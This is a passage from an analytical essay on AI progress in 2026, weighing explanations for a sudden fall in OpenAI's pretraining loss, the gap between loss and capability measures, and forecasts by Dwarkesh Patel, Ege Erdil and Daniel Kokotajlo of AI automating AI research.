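- Its training data may have improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs only 3.7 times.
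- The shape of the curve may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, but it did so with GPT-4o, in 2024, so that change alone can't explain a break in 2026.

AI's help with research could also have contributed, since none of these explanations rules it out. For example, a coding agent may have found the bugs in a training run or filtered the data. But Pachocki writes only that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come "as soon as 2027", so he doesn't seem to count the fall in 2026 as that wave.

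Broader measures of capability stayed on trend in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between these measures and OpenAI's perplexity, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could get much better at predicting the next word without improving as much at long tasks.

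Capability can also rise while loss stays about the same. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's falling loss curve in December, warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect this stage at all. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

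A skeptic who tracked only loss would have seen almost three calm years while AI became far more capable, and someone who tracked only capability scores would have missed the break in 2026. METR's researchers face this difficulty with their own tests too, as they acknowledge in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

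The next few models should help show which explanation is right. If gw is right, OpenAI will use up its backlog of research and loss will fall more slowly again. If AI is driving the improvement, loss should keep falling quickly even if OpenAI stops adding chips and staff faster than before. A single change from slower to faster progress fits both explanations, because a one-time jump in research effort can also speed up progress without a runaway.

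### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the evidence is already strong. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he had changed his mind (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030, or even in 2027.

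Patel reasons from fields where answers are easy to check, especially mathematics, where AI went from modest results to major ones very quickly. Some results in AI research are also easy to check, such as whether a program runs or whether a new training method lowers the loss. If AI can learn to do mathematics by trying many approaches and keeping those that work, it might learn to do AI research the same way. Patel also cites METR's findings from three months inside Anthropic as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development.

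AI's record in mathematics shows that an ability can be almost useless for years and then become very useful within months, even while the underlying measurements change gradually. This undermines any forecast that assumes AI's contribution to research will keep growing at its past pace. The record is weaker evidence of a runaway, because a proof rarely helps to build a better AI system. AI research is also slower to check, since a computer can verify a proof with little computation, while a test of a new training method may need thousands of chips for weeks.

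In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These positions are closer than they sound. Erdil's probability of 20% is the same as odds of one to four. Evidence that is four times as likely when an explosion is approaching as when it isn't would therefore bring him to 50%. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their difference was not huge and that society needs a plan either way. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so another year of startling new abilities would not show that he was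 wrong.
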